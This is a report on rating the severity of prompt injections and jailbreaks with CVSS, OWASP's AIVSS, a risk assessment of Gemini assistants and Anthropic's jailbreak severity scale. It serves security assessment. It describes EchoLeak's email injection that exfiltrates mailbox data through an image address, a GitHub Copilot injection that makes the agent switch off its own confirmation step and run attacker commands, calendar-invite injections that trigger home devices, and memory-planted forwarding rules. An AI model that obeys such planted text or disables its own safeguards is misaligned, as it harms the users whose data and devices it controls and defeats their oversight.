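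| Group | Answers it combines | Levels | Level for case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack vector, privileges, user interaction | 0 to 2 | 1, because the worker takes part |
| 2 | Attack complexity, attack requirements | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Harm to the vulnerable system | 0 to 2 | 1, because confidentiality loss is high but integrity loss isn't |
| 4 | Harm to subsequent systems | 0 to 2 | 2, because there is no high loss there |
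| 5 | Whether attackers are using the flaw | 0 to 2 | 0, the default |
| 6 | Whether a high loss falls on something the organisation needs most | 0 to 1 | 0, the default |

The defaults assume the worst. If the scorer leaves the threat question blank, the method assumes that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

The levels for case A form the key 101200. Debian (2023) distributes a Python version of Red Hat's calculator for this method, and the lookup table in its *constants4.py* file lists 7.2 for this key.

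That figure is for the most severe vector in the set, and case A is slightly less severe because it has no availability loss. The method makes a small deduction for this. The next set down for harm scores 5.7, which is 1.5 lower. The method divides that gap into eight steps, and case A is two steps down, so it accounts for a quarter of the gap, or 0.375. The method then averages the deductions across every group that has a lower neighbour. Case A has four of these (groups 3 and 6 count as one) and the other three deductions are zero, so the final deduction is 0.375 / 4, or about 0.09. The result is 7.11, which rounds to 7.1.

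The vector behind this score records a low-complexity network attack that needs no special conditions and no privileges, with passive user interaction. It puts the high confidentiality loss and the low integrity loss on the vulnerable system, and records no harm to subsequent systems.

Nobody needs to calculate a score by hand, because NVD's site has a calculator. NVD's *CVSS v4.0 Official Support* describes it as based on FIRST's calculator.

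Case A scores 7.1 in both versions, but the agreement is a coincidence that disappears when the scorer moves the system boundary. The previous section gave three ways to record the same theft, and they score as follows:

| How the scorer records the theft | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary around the assistant and its access to the mailbox | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Boundary around the model alone | 8.2 | 6.3 |
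| Boundary around the model alone, with control of its output as a high integrity loss | 8.2 | 8.4 |

Drawing the boundary around the model alone raises the score in CVSS 3.1 and lowers it in 4.0. Version 3.1 gives a higher score to harm that crosses the boundary, while the experts' table in version 4.0 ranks harm that falls only on a subsequent system below the same harm to the vulnerable system. A team that moves from 3.1 to 4.0 and keeps the narrow boundary could see its prompt injections fall from high to medium severity without any change in the product.

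User interaction also affects scores unevenly in version 4.0. Changing the answer for case A from "passive" to "none" raises the score from 7.1 to 8.8, but changing it to "active" lowers the score only to 7.0. So a scorer should consider carefully whether any user takes part, but needn't spend long choosing between "passive" and "active".

The threat answer changes the score more in version 4.0 than in version 3.1. If nobody has reported an attack or published a working example, case A falls from 7.1 to 5.0 in version 4.0, but the equivalent answer in version 3.1 lowers it only to 6.5. This helps with scoring injections that researchers have reported privately, if someone fills in the answer.

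Case B still scores 0, because version 4.0 also gives a 0 when all the harm grades are "none". A scorer who counts the insults as a high integrity loss gets 8.7, an even worse result than in version 3.1.

A CVSS score can reflect harm to people through group 4. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, shows that the group's most severe level applies only to threats to human safety. If a doctor requests a summary and the hospital assistant omits a drug allergy from it, a high integrity loss alone scores 7.1, and the special safety value raises the score to 9.2.

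### EchoLeak

The security research group Aim Labs gave the name EchoLeak to an indirect injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's email, documents and chats. Its CVE record, CVE-2025-32711, dates from June 11, 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, that there was no evidence of real attacks and that customers didn't need to take any action.

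The attacker emailed someone at the target company. The email's instructions were worded as if they were meant for the human recipient, which helped them get past Microsoft's injection filter. The recipient never had to open the email. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email as background material and followed its instructions to find sensitive information and put it in the address of an image that the recipient's browser would request.

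Browsers can block this kind of leak with a content security policy, a list of the sites a page may load material from. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists a bypass of that policy among the attack's techniques. Aim Labs bypassed the policy by sending the request through a Microsoft service on the permitted list. EchoLeak therefore combined a prompt injection with a fairly conventional web security problem.

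Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, and NVD scored it 7.5. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces both vectors. They agree on network access, low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, a high confidentiality loss and no availability loss. They differ in two places:

- **Microsoft:** S:C and I:L, for changed Scope and a low integrity loss
- **NVD:** S:U and I:N, for unchanged Scope and no integrity loss

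The formula shows how much each disagreement is worth:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| No integrity loss | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.6 |
| Low integrity loss | 8.2 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the difference and integrity for 0.7. In version 4.0, the disagreement about integrity would change the score by only 0.1 points. With no harm to subsequent systems, the score would be 8.7 without the low integrity loss and 8.8 with it.

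Neither organisation's entry gives reasons, but the public description suggests an explanation. It is a single sentence describing a command injection in Copilot that lets an unauthorised outsider obtain information over a network. An analyst with only that sentence would find disclosure, but no modification and no crossed security boundary. In *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Nozomi Networks Inc. as of 08/17/2023* (2023), NVD's reason for rejecting a scope change for an unrelated flaw is "No identification of security boundaries being crossed." Microsoft knew how its product worked and may have counted the documents, or the browser that leaked the data, as a separate component.

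Both answers on Scope are defensible. Services such as SharePoint, where companies keep shared documents, control access to their own files, which supports Microsoft's answer. But Copilot already had legitimate access to those files, which supports NVD's answer by the reasoning this report applied to case A. The researchers called EchoLeak an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that outside text had led the model to leak privileged data. CVSS defines Scope differently, so the term doesn't support Microsoft's answer.

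Microsoft's rating of low integrity loss for EchoLeak is harder to justify from the public description, which includes nothing comparable to the attacker's ability in case A to send mail in the worker's name. Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's answer as an integrity loss.

Microsoft and NVD both answered that no user interaction was necessary, which is also open to question. The victim had to ask Copilot something before it would retrieve the email, just as the worker in case A had to ask for a summary. If the right answer is "required", Microsoft's score falls to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5, which is medium severity.

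Microsoft's full vector also includes three temporal metrics, which record that no exploit code was available, an official fix existed, and Microsoft had confirmed the flaw. These multiply the base score of 9.3 by 0.91, 0.95 and 1, which gives 8.1 after rounding up. The 8.1 describes the situation on publication day better than the 9.3 that most coverage reported, because the fix was in place before EchoLeak became public.

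The record history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA first rated the technical impact of the same flaw "partial", then changed the rating to "total" three days later. The flaw was first filed under CWE-77, command injection, and is now listed under CWE-74, a broader class of injection. Neither is CWE-1427, the entry written for prompts, so anyone who counts prompt injections by searching for CWE-1427 will miss EchoLeak.

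### Other injections with published scores

Four more CVE records show how much a score can owe to the software around the model. All four use version 3.1.

| CVE record | Product | Scope and harm | Exploitability | Score and who assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 | LangChain, a framework for building agents | S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | 9.8, NVD |
| CVE-2024-5565 | Vanna, a library that answers questions about databases | S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N | 8.1, the security company JFrog |
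| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, for programmers | S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | 7.8, Microsoft |
| CVE-2025-59252 | Microsoft 365 Word Copilot | S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | 9.3, Microsoft |

The LangChain flaw was in a component that solved maths problems by asking a model to translate the user's question into Python, then running whatever code it returned. An attacker could write a question that made the model produce hostile code. The flaw scored 9.8 because it let a stranger run code on the server, and any other flaw that allowed this as easily would get the same score. Running the code in a sandbox, where it can't touch anything important, would remove most of the harm, although the model would be just as easy to fool.

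Vanna had nearly the same problem. It asked a model to write code for a chart and ran that code, so an injection could replace the chart code with the attacker's program. JFrog rated Vanna's attack complexity "high", while NVD had rated LangChain's "low", and this accounts for the whole difference between Vanna's score of 8.1 and LangChain's 9.8. JFrog may have had a good reason for its rating, but a customer comparing the two scores would probably conclude that the LangChain flaw did more damage, even though the harm grades are identical.

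The GitHub Copilot attack relied on the agent's ability to change its own settings. Text injected into a project could get Copilot to edit a configuration file so that it no longer asked the programmer before running commands, and then to run the attacker's commands. Here too, the harm grades come from code execution. The conventional flaw is that Copilot could turn off its own safety check without permission. A developer could fix that without making the model better at recognising hostile text.

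Microsoft scored the GitHub Copilot attack as local and requiring user interaction, but scored EchoLeak as a network attack requiring none. In both, the attacker plants text and waits for somebody to use the assistant. The difference is reasonable, because a programmer has to open or work on the hostile project, which is more than the EchoLeak victim had to do. It still has a large effect on the score, which would have been 8.8 if Microsoft had scored the GitHub Copilot attack as "network" and changed nothing else.

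The Word Copilot flaw has the same vector as EchoLeak, including the temporal answers, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives the same temporal score of 8.1. Microsoft describes the flaw as command injection that discloses information, but doesn't explain how the attacker delivers the command. The flaw may be similar to EchoLeak or closer to a traditional bug, and the score doesn't indicate which. CISA judged that attackers could automate EchoLeak but, according to GCVE (2025), answered "no" for the Word flaw. CVSS version 3.1 has no question about automation, and the one in version 4.0 doesn't affect the score.

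Of the records here, EchoLeak's score depends most on the injection, because the harm is the model disclosing data it was allowed to read. Even so, Microsoft could have reduced the confidentiality loss to "none" by closing the image route, if that was the only way for data to get out. For the three code execution flaws and the data leak, the published score measures what the model could reach once an injection succeeded, and is a poor guide to how easily an injection succeeds.

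### Putting a jailbreak through CVSS

Most jailbreaks never get a CVE record, because a user who persuades a model to write forbidden text usually causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the developer's system. Mansour Bahar and Wazan similarly argue that jailbreaks manipulate a model's behaviour and can't easily be classed as technical vulnerabilities. Vendors also assign many of the records for their own products, and Microsoft and Red Hat both treat harmful content separately from security flaws.

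A flaw in a hosted product can have a public record if the vendor wants to publish one. EchoLeak's record, for example, carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Hosting is still sometimes offered as another reason for not publishing a record, because customers have no version to update when a model runs only on its developer's servers, so the record is less useful to them.

Nothing stops a scorer from entering a jailbreak into the calculator anyway. In case C, a paying user gets a capable model to write working exploit code. The exploitability answers are network, low complexity, low privileges and no user interaction. The harm could go in as any of the following:

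| How the scorer treats the harm | Scope and harm grades | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's system suffers no loss | S:U/C:N/I:N/A:N | 0.0 |
| Control of the output is a low integrity loss | S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N | 4.3 |
| Control of the output is a high integrity loss | S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N | 6.5 |
| The attacked program suffers a total loss | S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H | 9.9 |

The 9.9 doesn't fit FIRST's guidance, although it comes closest to what people fear about such a jailbreak. FIRST tells analysts to score the outcome "most directly and predictably associated with the attack", and somebody still has to use the code against a target. The program that the code attacks also has a flaw, which should get its own CVE record and score, so adding that harm to the jailbreak's score would count it twice.

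A score of 0 follows the rules most closely, but it would be the same if the user had obtained only an explanation of a common scam. Counting control of the output as a high integrity loss still doesn't distinguish the two results, since both then score 6.5. That assumption also puts the exploit code below the rude chatbot, which scores 7.5 because the shopper didn't need an account.

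## Adjusting the score for agents that act through tools

The CVSS score of 7.1 for case A covers one email, one summary and one stolen mailbox. The same email could do more harm if the assistant worked unattended, kept a memory or called other agents, and a base score would reflect only part of that extra harm.

An assistant might act on new mail overnight, when nobody is there to notice anything odd. CVSS 4.0 partly accounts for this, since the score rises to 8.8 when no user takes part. But the base score doesn't reflect how long the attack might go unnoticed.

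If the assistant has a memory, the attacker's email could plant a rule there, such as forwarding every future invoice to an outside address, and the assistant would keep following it after the worker had deleted the email. Stealing the mailbox once already gets a "high" confidentiality grade, which is the maximum, so stealing it every day gets the same grade.

An attacker who takes control of an assistant may also gain the permissions of any agents it can pass requests to, such as one that pays suppliers. CVSS 4.0 can record this as harm to subsequent systems, but a vendor who publishes a base score often doesn't know which agents a customer has connected.

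### How AIVSS calculates a score

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which OWASP is still drafting, adds points to a CVSS score for features like these. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026. It appears to be the newest version, and the security company Spektion still listed it as current in mid-2026.

The scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 score (a 3.1 score isn't allowed) and rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0.0 if the agent lacks the feature, 0.5 if the feature is limited, or 1.0 if it is fully present. The ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, which goes into two equations:

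uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. The score would rise nearly to 10 for an agent with every feature and stay the same for an agent with none.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP justifies the high default of 0.97 by pointing out that many of these exploits are written in plain language, which needs no compiling, and that attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

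The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial defences and 0.67 for strong, validated defences. The default is 1.00. The scorer rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the CVSS severity bands to rate it.

### Case A with two different assistants

Suppose the attacker's email reaches two versions of the assistant. The first can read the mailbox and write summaries for the worker, but it can't send anything, and its display loads no images or links that could carry data out. The second sends mail without confirmation, as in the original case, and also has long-term memory.

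| Factor | What scores 0.0 | What scores 1.0 | Read-only | Sends and remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts directly drive tools and planning | 0.5 | 1.0 |
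| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak guardrails | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Complete logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory that lasts across sessions | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles or cross between customers | 0.0 | 0.0 |
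| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **3.0** | **5.5** |

Some of these ratings are debatable. An agent that can send mail to any address has more than the "heavily scoped" access rated 0.5 for tools, but much less than control of a company's cloud systems, so 0.5 seems the closer rating.

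The CVSS scores also differ. The read-only assistant can't leak the mailbox, but the attacker can still falsify a summary that the worker relies on. This is a low integrity loss with no loss of confidentiality or availability, which scores 5.3 in version 4.0. The second assistant keeps its score of 7.1 from the previous section.

| Step | Read-only | Sends and remembers |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 score | 5.3 | 7.1 |
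| Gap to 10 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Factor sum / 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Uplift, with a threat multiplier of 0.97 | 4.7 × 0.30 × 0.97 = 1.37 | 2.9 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.55 |
| CVSS score plus uplift | 6.67 | 8.65 |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **AIVSS** | **6.7 (medium)** | **8.6 (high)** |

(The unrounded figure in the last column is 8.647, so it rounds down.)

The second assistant can do far more, but its uplift is only 0.18 points larger. The two assistants' CVSS scores already differed by 1.8 points, and their AIVSS scores differ by about 2.0. Memory accounts for very little of the difference. Raising persistence from 0.5 to 1.0 adds only 0.14 points to the second assistant's score, even though a saved rule could turn one theft into months of thefts. Connecting the assistant to a complex network of other agents would add 0.28 points, unless the scorer also recorded harm to those agents in the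 CVSS vector.

The threat multiplier also has a modest effect. If the attack on the second assistant were only theoretical, its AIVSS score would fall from 8.6 to 7.9, which is still high. The equivalent change in CVSS 4.0 lowers the same attack's score from 7.1 to 5.0.

### Counting the same ability twice

Much of what AIVSS adds for tools and autonomy is already in the CVSS score. The second assistant gets a high confidentiality grade because it can send out the mailbox's contents without asking anyone. AIVSS then adds 1.5 points to the factor sum because the assistant has a sending tool and uses it without asking, which raises the final score by about 0.4 points.

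OWASP instructs scorers to grade harm to subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools, delegated permissions and links to other agents. Tools and links to other agents are also two of the ten factors, so the overlap is hard to avoid.

The overlap matters more in the middle of the scale than when the CVSS score is near 10, where there is little room to raise it. In one of OWASP's worked examples, malware feeds false readings to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's supply. The CVSS score is 6.9, with high integrity and availability losses. The agent gets full marks for autonomy and tools because it controls the pumps by itself, and the AIVSS score is 9.2. Without those two factors it would be 8.6, which is high instead of critical. A medium score is too low for cutting off a city's water, so the increase improves the result.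 But the low score is due to how CVSS grades the harm, and an agent that controlled something trivial with equal freedom would get the same marks for autonomy.

The project justifies the uplift by arguing that agents expand the "blast radius" of a technical flaw. It compares an SQL injection in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database and email the contents to a competitor. This is a fair criticism of reusing the passive tool's CVSS score for the agent. But a scorer who starts from the agent's actual abilities, as the instructions require, has already counted its ability to email the data.

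The persistence and opacity factors fill gaps in CVSS base scores, which don't account for how long an attacker's influence lasts or whether anyone could reconstruct what happened. Non-determinism is a stranger addition because it raises the score, even though an injection that works only some of the time is harder to exploit. OWASP argues that unpredictable behaviour calls for thinking in probabilities, but the formula has no input for an attack success rate.

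It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the particular attack. The rating scale is based on whether the agent has a feature, but in the worked examples OWASP sometimes gives 0.0 because a feature isn't relevant to the scenario. This choice can change the score considerably. Suppose an injection gets a powerful agent to write one rude sentence to the attacker, which scores 0 in CVSS. The published procedure makes no exception for a CVSS score of 0, so if the agent's features add up to 8.0, the formula gives 7.8, which is high severity, even though the finding is harmless. If the scorer counts only language and non-determinism, because no other feature played a part, the formula gives 1.9.

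### Averaging away a critical score

The version 0.5 formula, which version 0.8 replaced, had a more obvious flaw. OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. A low factor sum for the agent therefore lowered the score, however severe the vulnerability was.

In one worked example, an attacker slips hostile code into a popular library for building agents and takes over every machine that runs it. The CVSS score was 9.3 and the factor sum was 1.0, so the result was (9.3 + 1.0) / 2 × 0.97, or 5.0, which lowered the rating from critical to medium. OWASP defended this at the time, writing that the low factor sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score" and that the flaw and the agent's features deserved equal weight. The defence isn't convincing, since an agent with few special features doesn't leave the owner of a hijacked machine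 any better off.

The same example scores 9.7 in version 0.8. The new formula alone would have raised the score to 9.4, and the rest of the increase comes from the project raising the factor sum from 1.0 to 6.5. The agent's features can no longer lower a score, because the uplift can't be negative.

Strong mitigation can still lower a finding's score below its CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the "baseline risk floor". It would take the second assistant from 8.6 to 5.8, below its CVSS score of 7.1. Even a 10 becomes 6.7 when multiplied by 0.67, the lowest mitigation factor, so a finding with strong mitigation can never be rated above medium. The project sets the minimum at 0.67 because it believes no defence can remove all the risk that an agent adds. It calls the figure provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

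If the developer makes the second assistant ask the worker before it sends anything, autonomy falls to 0.0 and user interaction becomes active, but this lowers the AIVSS score only from 8.6 to 8.3. The score falls to 6.9 if the scorer also counts the confirmation step as a partial mitigation, or to 5.6 if they count it as a strong one. So the score depends mostly on whether the scorer thinks workers read the prompt before clicking "yes". Removing the assistant's permission to send is easier to score. It lowers the CVSS score to 5.3 and the AIVSS score to 6.9, even if the assistant keeps its memory.

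### Where the weights come from

All ten factors have the same weight, so a plain-language interface can raise the score as much as the freedom to act without approval. The weights and the worked ratings come from the project members' judgement, not from incident data.

Those judgements changed considerably between versions 0.5 and 0.8. Both versions include a scenario in which an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1 in both, but the final score rose from 3.0 to 7.1. With the old factor sum of 4.0, the new formula would have given 5.2. The rest of the rise comes from new ratings, mainly because memory, opacity and self-modification went from 0.0 to 1.0 for much the same attack.

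In December 2025, OWASP surveyed its contributors about which agent risks are most severe. The average scores for the ten risks were close together, with a spread of at most 31% of the available range, and OWASP took this as support for combining many factors. Close averages could also mean that the respondents disagreed and their differences cancelled out. OWASP also asked about kinds of risk, such as misused tools and poisoned memory, not about how much each factor should count. The survey ranking doesn't match the worked AIVSS scores very well. Contributors put goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, but it has the lowest score of the ten. Cascading failures, which they ranked near the bottom, score 9.4.

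The project warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not meaningful distances, and tells users not to average them or rank findings by decimals within a band. This advice is sensible, though the formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal numbers. The advice also makes the boundaries between bands matter a lot. Two half-point disagreements about the factors would move the read-only assistant from 6.7 (medium) to 7.1 (high).

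The severity bands may not separate findings on agents well. Before the uplift, the ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. The project chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so they aren't a fair sample, but a team whose backlog is mostly critical findings would need another way to prioritize them. OWASP is drafting a decision-tree method called SSVC to go with the scores.

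### A risk assessment of Google's assistants

A different approach is to rate the consequences for the user and leave out the agent's features. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) did this for assistants built on Google's Gemini models. They adapted threat analysis and risk assessment, a procedure from an automotive cybersecurity standard, to private individuals who use the assistants for email, calendars and home appliances.

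Their attacks began with an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document whose title contained instructions. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title and the instructions entered its context. Google had designed the system so that its specialised agents couldn't call one another directly, but the calendar agent's output went to the central model, which could call any of them. The injected instructions were to wait until the user typed something like "thanks", and then have the home agent open a window or start the boiler. Other attacks opened apps on the user's phone. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks one of these, which streamed video of the user through Zoom, into stages. The invitation gave the attacker initial access, a false description of the assistant's role got it to exceed its task, and the video was the final objective.

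Nassi and colleagues rate the impact of each attack from negligible to critical on four scales: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The overall impact is the worst of the four ratings, so a severe privacy loss isn't rated lower because there was no financial loss. For instance, a financial loss is critical above $10,000, and a privacy loss is critical if the attacker gets emails, passwords or live video.

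For likelihood, they average six ratings from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. A typical attack in the study gets:

- 3 for equipment, because a laptop is enough
- 2 for expertise, at the level of a computer science graduate
- 3 for opportunity, because the attacker can strike at any time
- 2 for knowledge, because the attacker needs the victim's email address
- 3 for preparation, which takes less than a day
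- 2 for user interaction, because the victim only has to do something routine

The average is 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A grid then maps likelihood and impact to one of six risk levels, from very low to critical.

| Risk before mitigation | Attack scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm |
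| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive content, starting the boiler, switching lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) are rated high or worse, although the paper gives the figure as 73%. The evidence behind the ratings varies. The paper describes the worm as something attackers could build from the email theft, and the disinformation rating relies on another researcher's earlier demonstration.

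This method is easy to apply to Case A. The read-only assistant can only mislead the worker, which is a minor harm on the scale, so the risk is medium. The second assistant leaks emails, which is a critical privacy loss, and the attack is about as easy as those in the study, so the risk is critical.

| Method | Read-only | Sends and remembers |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 base score | 5.3 (medium) | 7.1 (high) |
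| AIVSS 0.8 | 6.7 (medium) | 8.6 (high) |
| Nassi and colleagues | Medium | Critical |

The risk assessment separates the two assistants most clearly, even though it doesn't rate autonomy or tools. It is no better at handling memory. Neither the impact scales nor the likelihood ratings account for how long an attack lasts, and the only scenario that relied on poisoning long-term memory got the lowest rating of the 14.

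Nassi and colleagues then rated the attacks again, assuming the assistant had a combination of defences, including checks on inputs and outputs, user confirmation, and limits on one agent or tool triggering another. They estimated that an attacker would need several months, a cluster of graphics processors, advanced AI expertise and knowledge of how the defences work. All 14 attacks became "unlikely". Six fell to medium risk, four to low and four to very low.

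Those new ratings are estimates, because the researchers didn't attack an assistant with the defences in place. The six likelihood ratings now average 1.17, just under 1.2, where "unlikely" ends. If an attacker needed only a graduate's expertise, as before, the average would be 1.33 and the six medium risks would all be high. The researchers argue through much of the paper that people wrongly assume these attacks take expertise and expensive hardware, so their own assumption that defences would make both necessary should be tested.

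Google deployed defences after the researchers reported the attacks in February 2025. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, classifiers to detect injections and stricter handling of links, and said it had rerun the original prompts, with many variations, in internal tests. These measures only partly match the combination that Nassi and colleagues rated, so the lower ratings don't describe the deployed product.

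## Scoring a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks

CVSS, AIVSS and the risk assessment of Google's assistants all measure harm to the system the attacker fooled or to somebody who relies on it. Case C involves no such harm. The people in danger run a different program, and they are not harmed if the user deletes the exploit code or reports the flaw to the program's maintainers.

The jailbreak can still be serious because it lets people attack the program who couldn't have done so before, including anyone the user shares the prompt with. Its severity depends on how hard the attack would have been without it, so it hardly matters if they could easily have attacked the program anyway.

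A scorer therefore has to compare what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and what the same attacker could do without it. The difference is the capability gain. FIRST has a similar rule for CVSS, which tells analysts to count only what the attacker gains. In CVSS that gain is access to a system, while in case C it is skill.

### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a widely used model went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about capability gain. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that removed all of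 Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public nearly the same capability.

Amazon researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, CNAS researcher Ben Hayum describes the export controls as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

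Anthropic and the administration described the finding very differently. Hayum quotes Anthropic as calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Hayum also writes that the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's own timeline doesn't mention this. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contains.

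The central question was whether the jailbreak let an attacker do anything they couldn't do before. An Anthropic source told Axios that when company officials learned of the controls, they argued to the administration that other models could do the same. On June 30 Anthropic published the results of testing other models on the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models. In its view, the researchers had only gotten responses to requests in the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

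This is the right comparison, but it is easy to get wrong. Much of the work of finding a flaw in a large program is knowing where to look, and a tester who already knows can unintentionally steer a weaker model to the right place. Anthropic doesn't describe the prompts it used or how many attempts each model had. The result for the exploit demonstration is more convincing because that task starts from a known flaw.

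Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked together "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. He didn't say there how severe the government now thought the jailbreak had been.

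### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) on the day the controls ended and published a fuller draft in July. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so the step from high to critical is much bigger than the step from low to medium.

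The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
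| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or might as well be |

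Two of the axes, capability gain and ease of weaponization, involve expertise, but the first concerns knowledge of security and the second concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if it speeds up professionals than if it only helps beginners. A finding can score high on one axis and low on the other, as when a technique produces an excellent exploit but only after a skilled prompter has spent a week working with the model. Attack success rate affects the score mainly through ease of weaponization, because a technique that needs many retries is harder to use.

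Capability gain also depends on the quality of the model's output. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 suspected flaws in a program, but only three are real and only an expert can tell which three. The gain is then smaller, because the attacker still needs the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

The calculation goes like this:

1. Rate capability gain, for which the maximum is 4. If the rating is zero, stop and record CJS-0, whatever the other axes would have shown.
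2. Rate the other three axes.
3. Add the four ratings and convert the total to a provisional level.
4. Decide whether to raise that level. Nobody may lower it.

The zero rule works like the CVSS rule that a flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. Without it, a prompt that produced nothing new would still score points for being famous and easy to use. If Anthropic's tests of the weaker models were sound, the Amazon finding would probably have scored 0 at this step.

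Step 4 exists because a sum can leave out relevant factors. Anthropic lists several possible reasons for raising a level. A single output may be severe enough to require a response on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. The jailbreak may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. The jailbreak may also be much more severe when combined with other unfixed findings.

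### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that many Java programs include. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a particular piece of text. Anthropic imagines three jailbreaks that each get a model to identify this flaw. Two take place in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found it, and the third takes place today.

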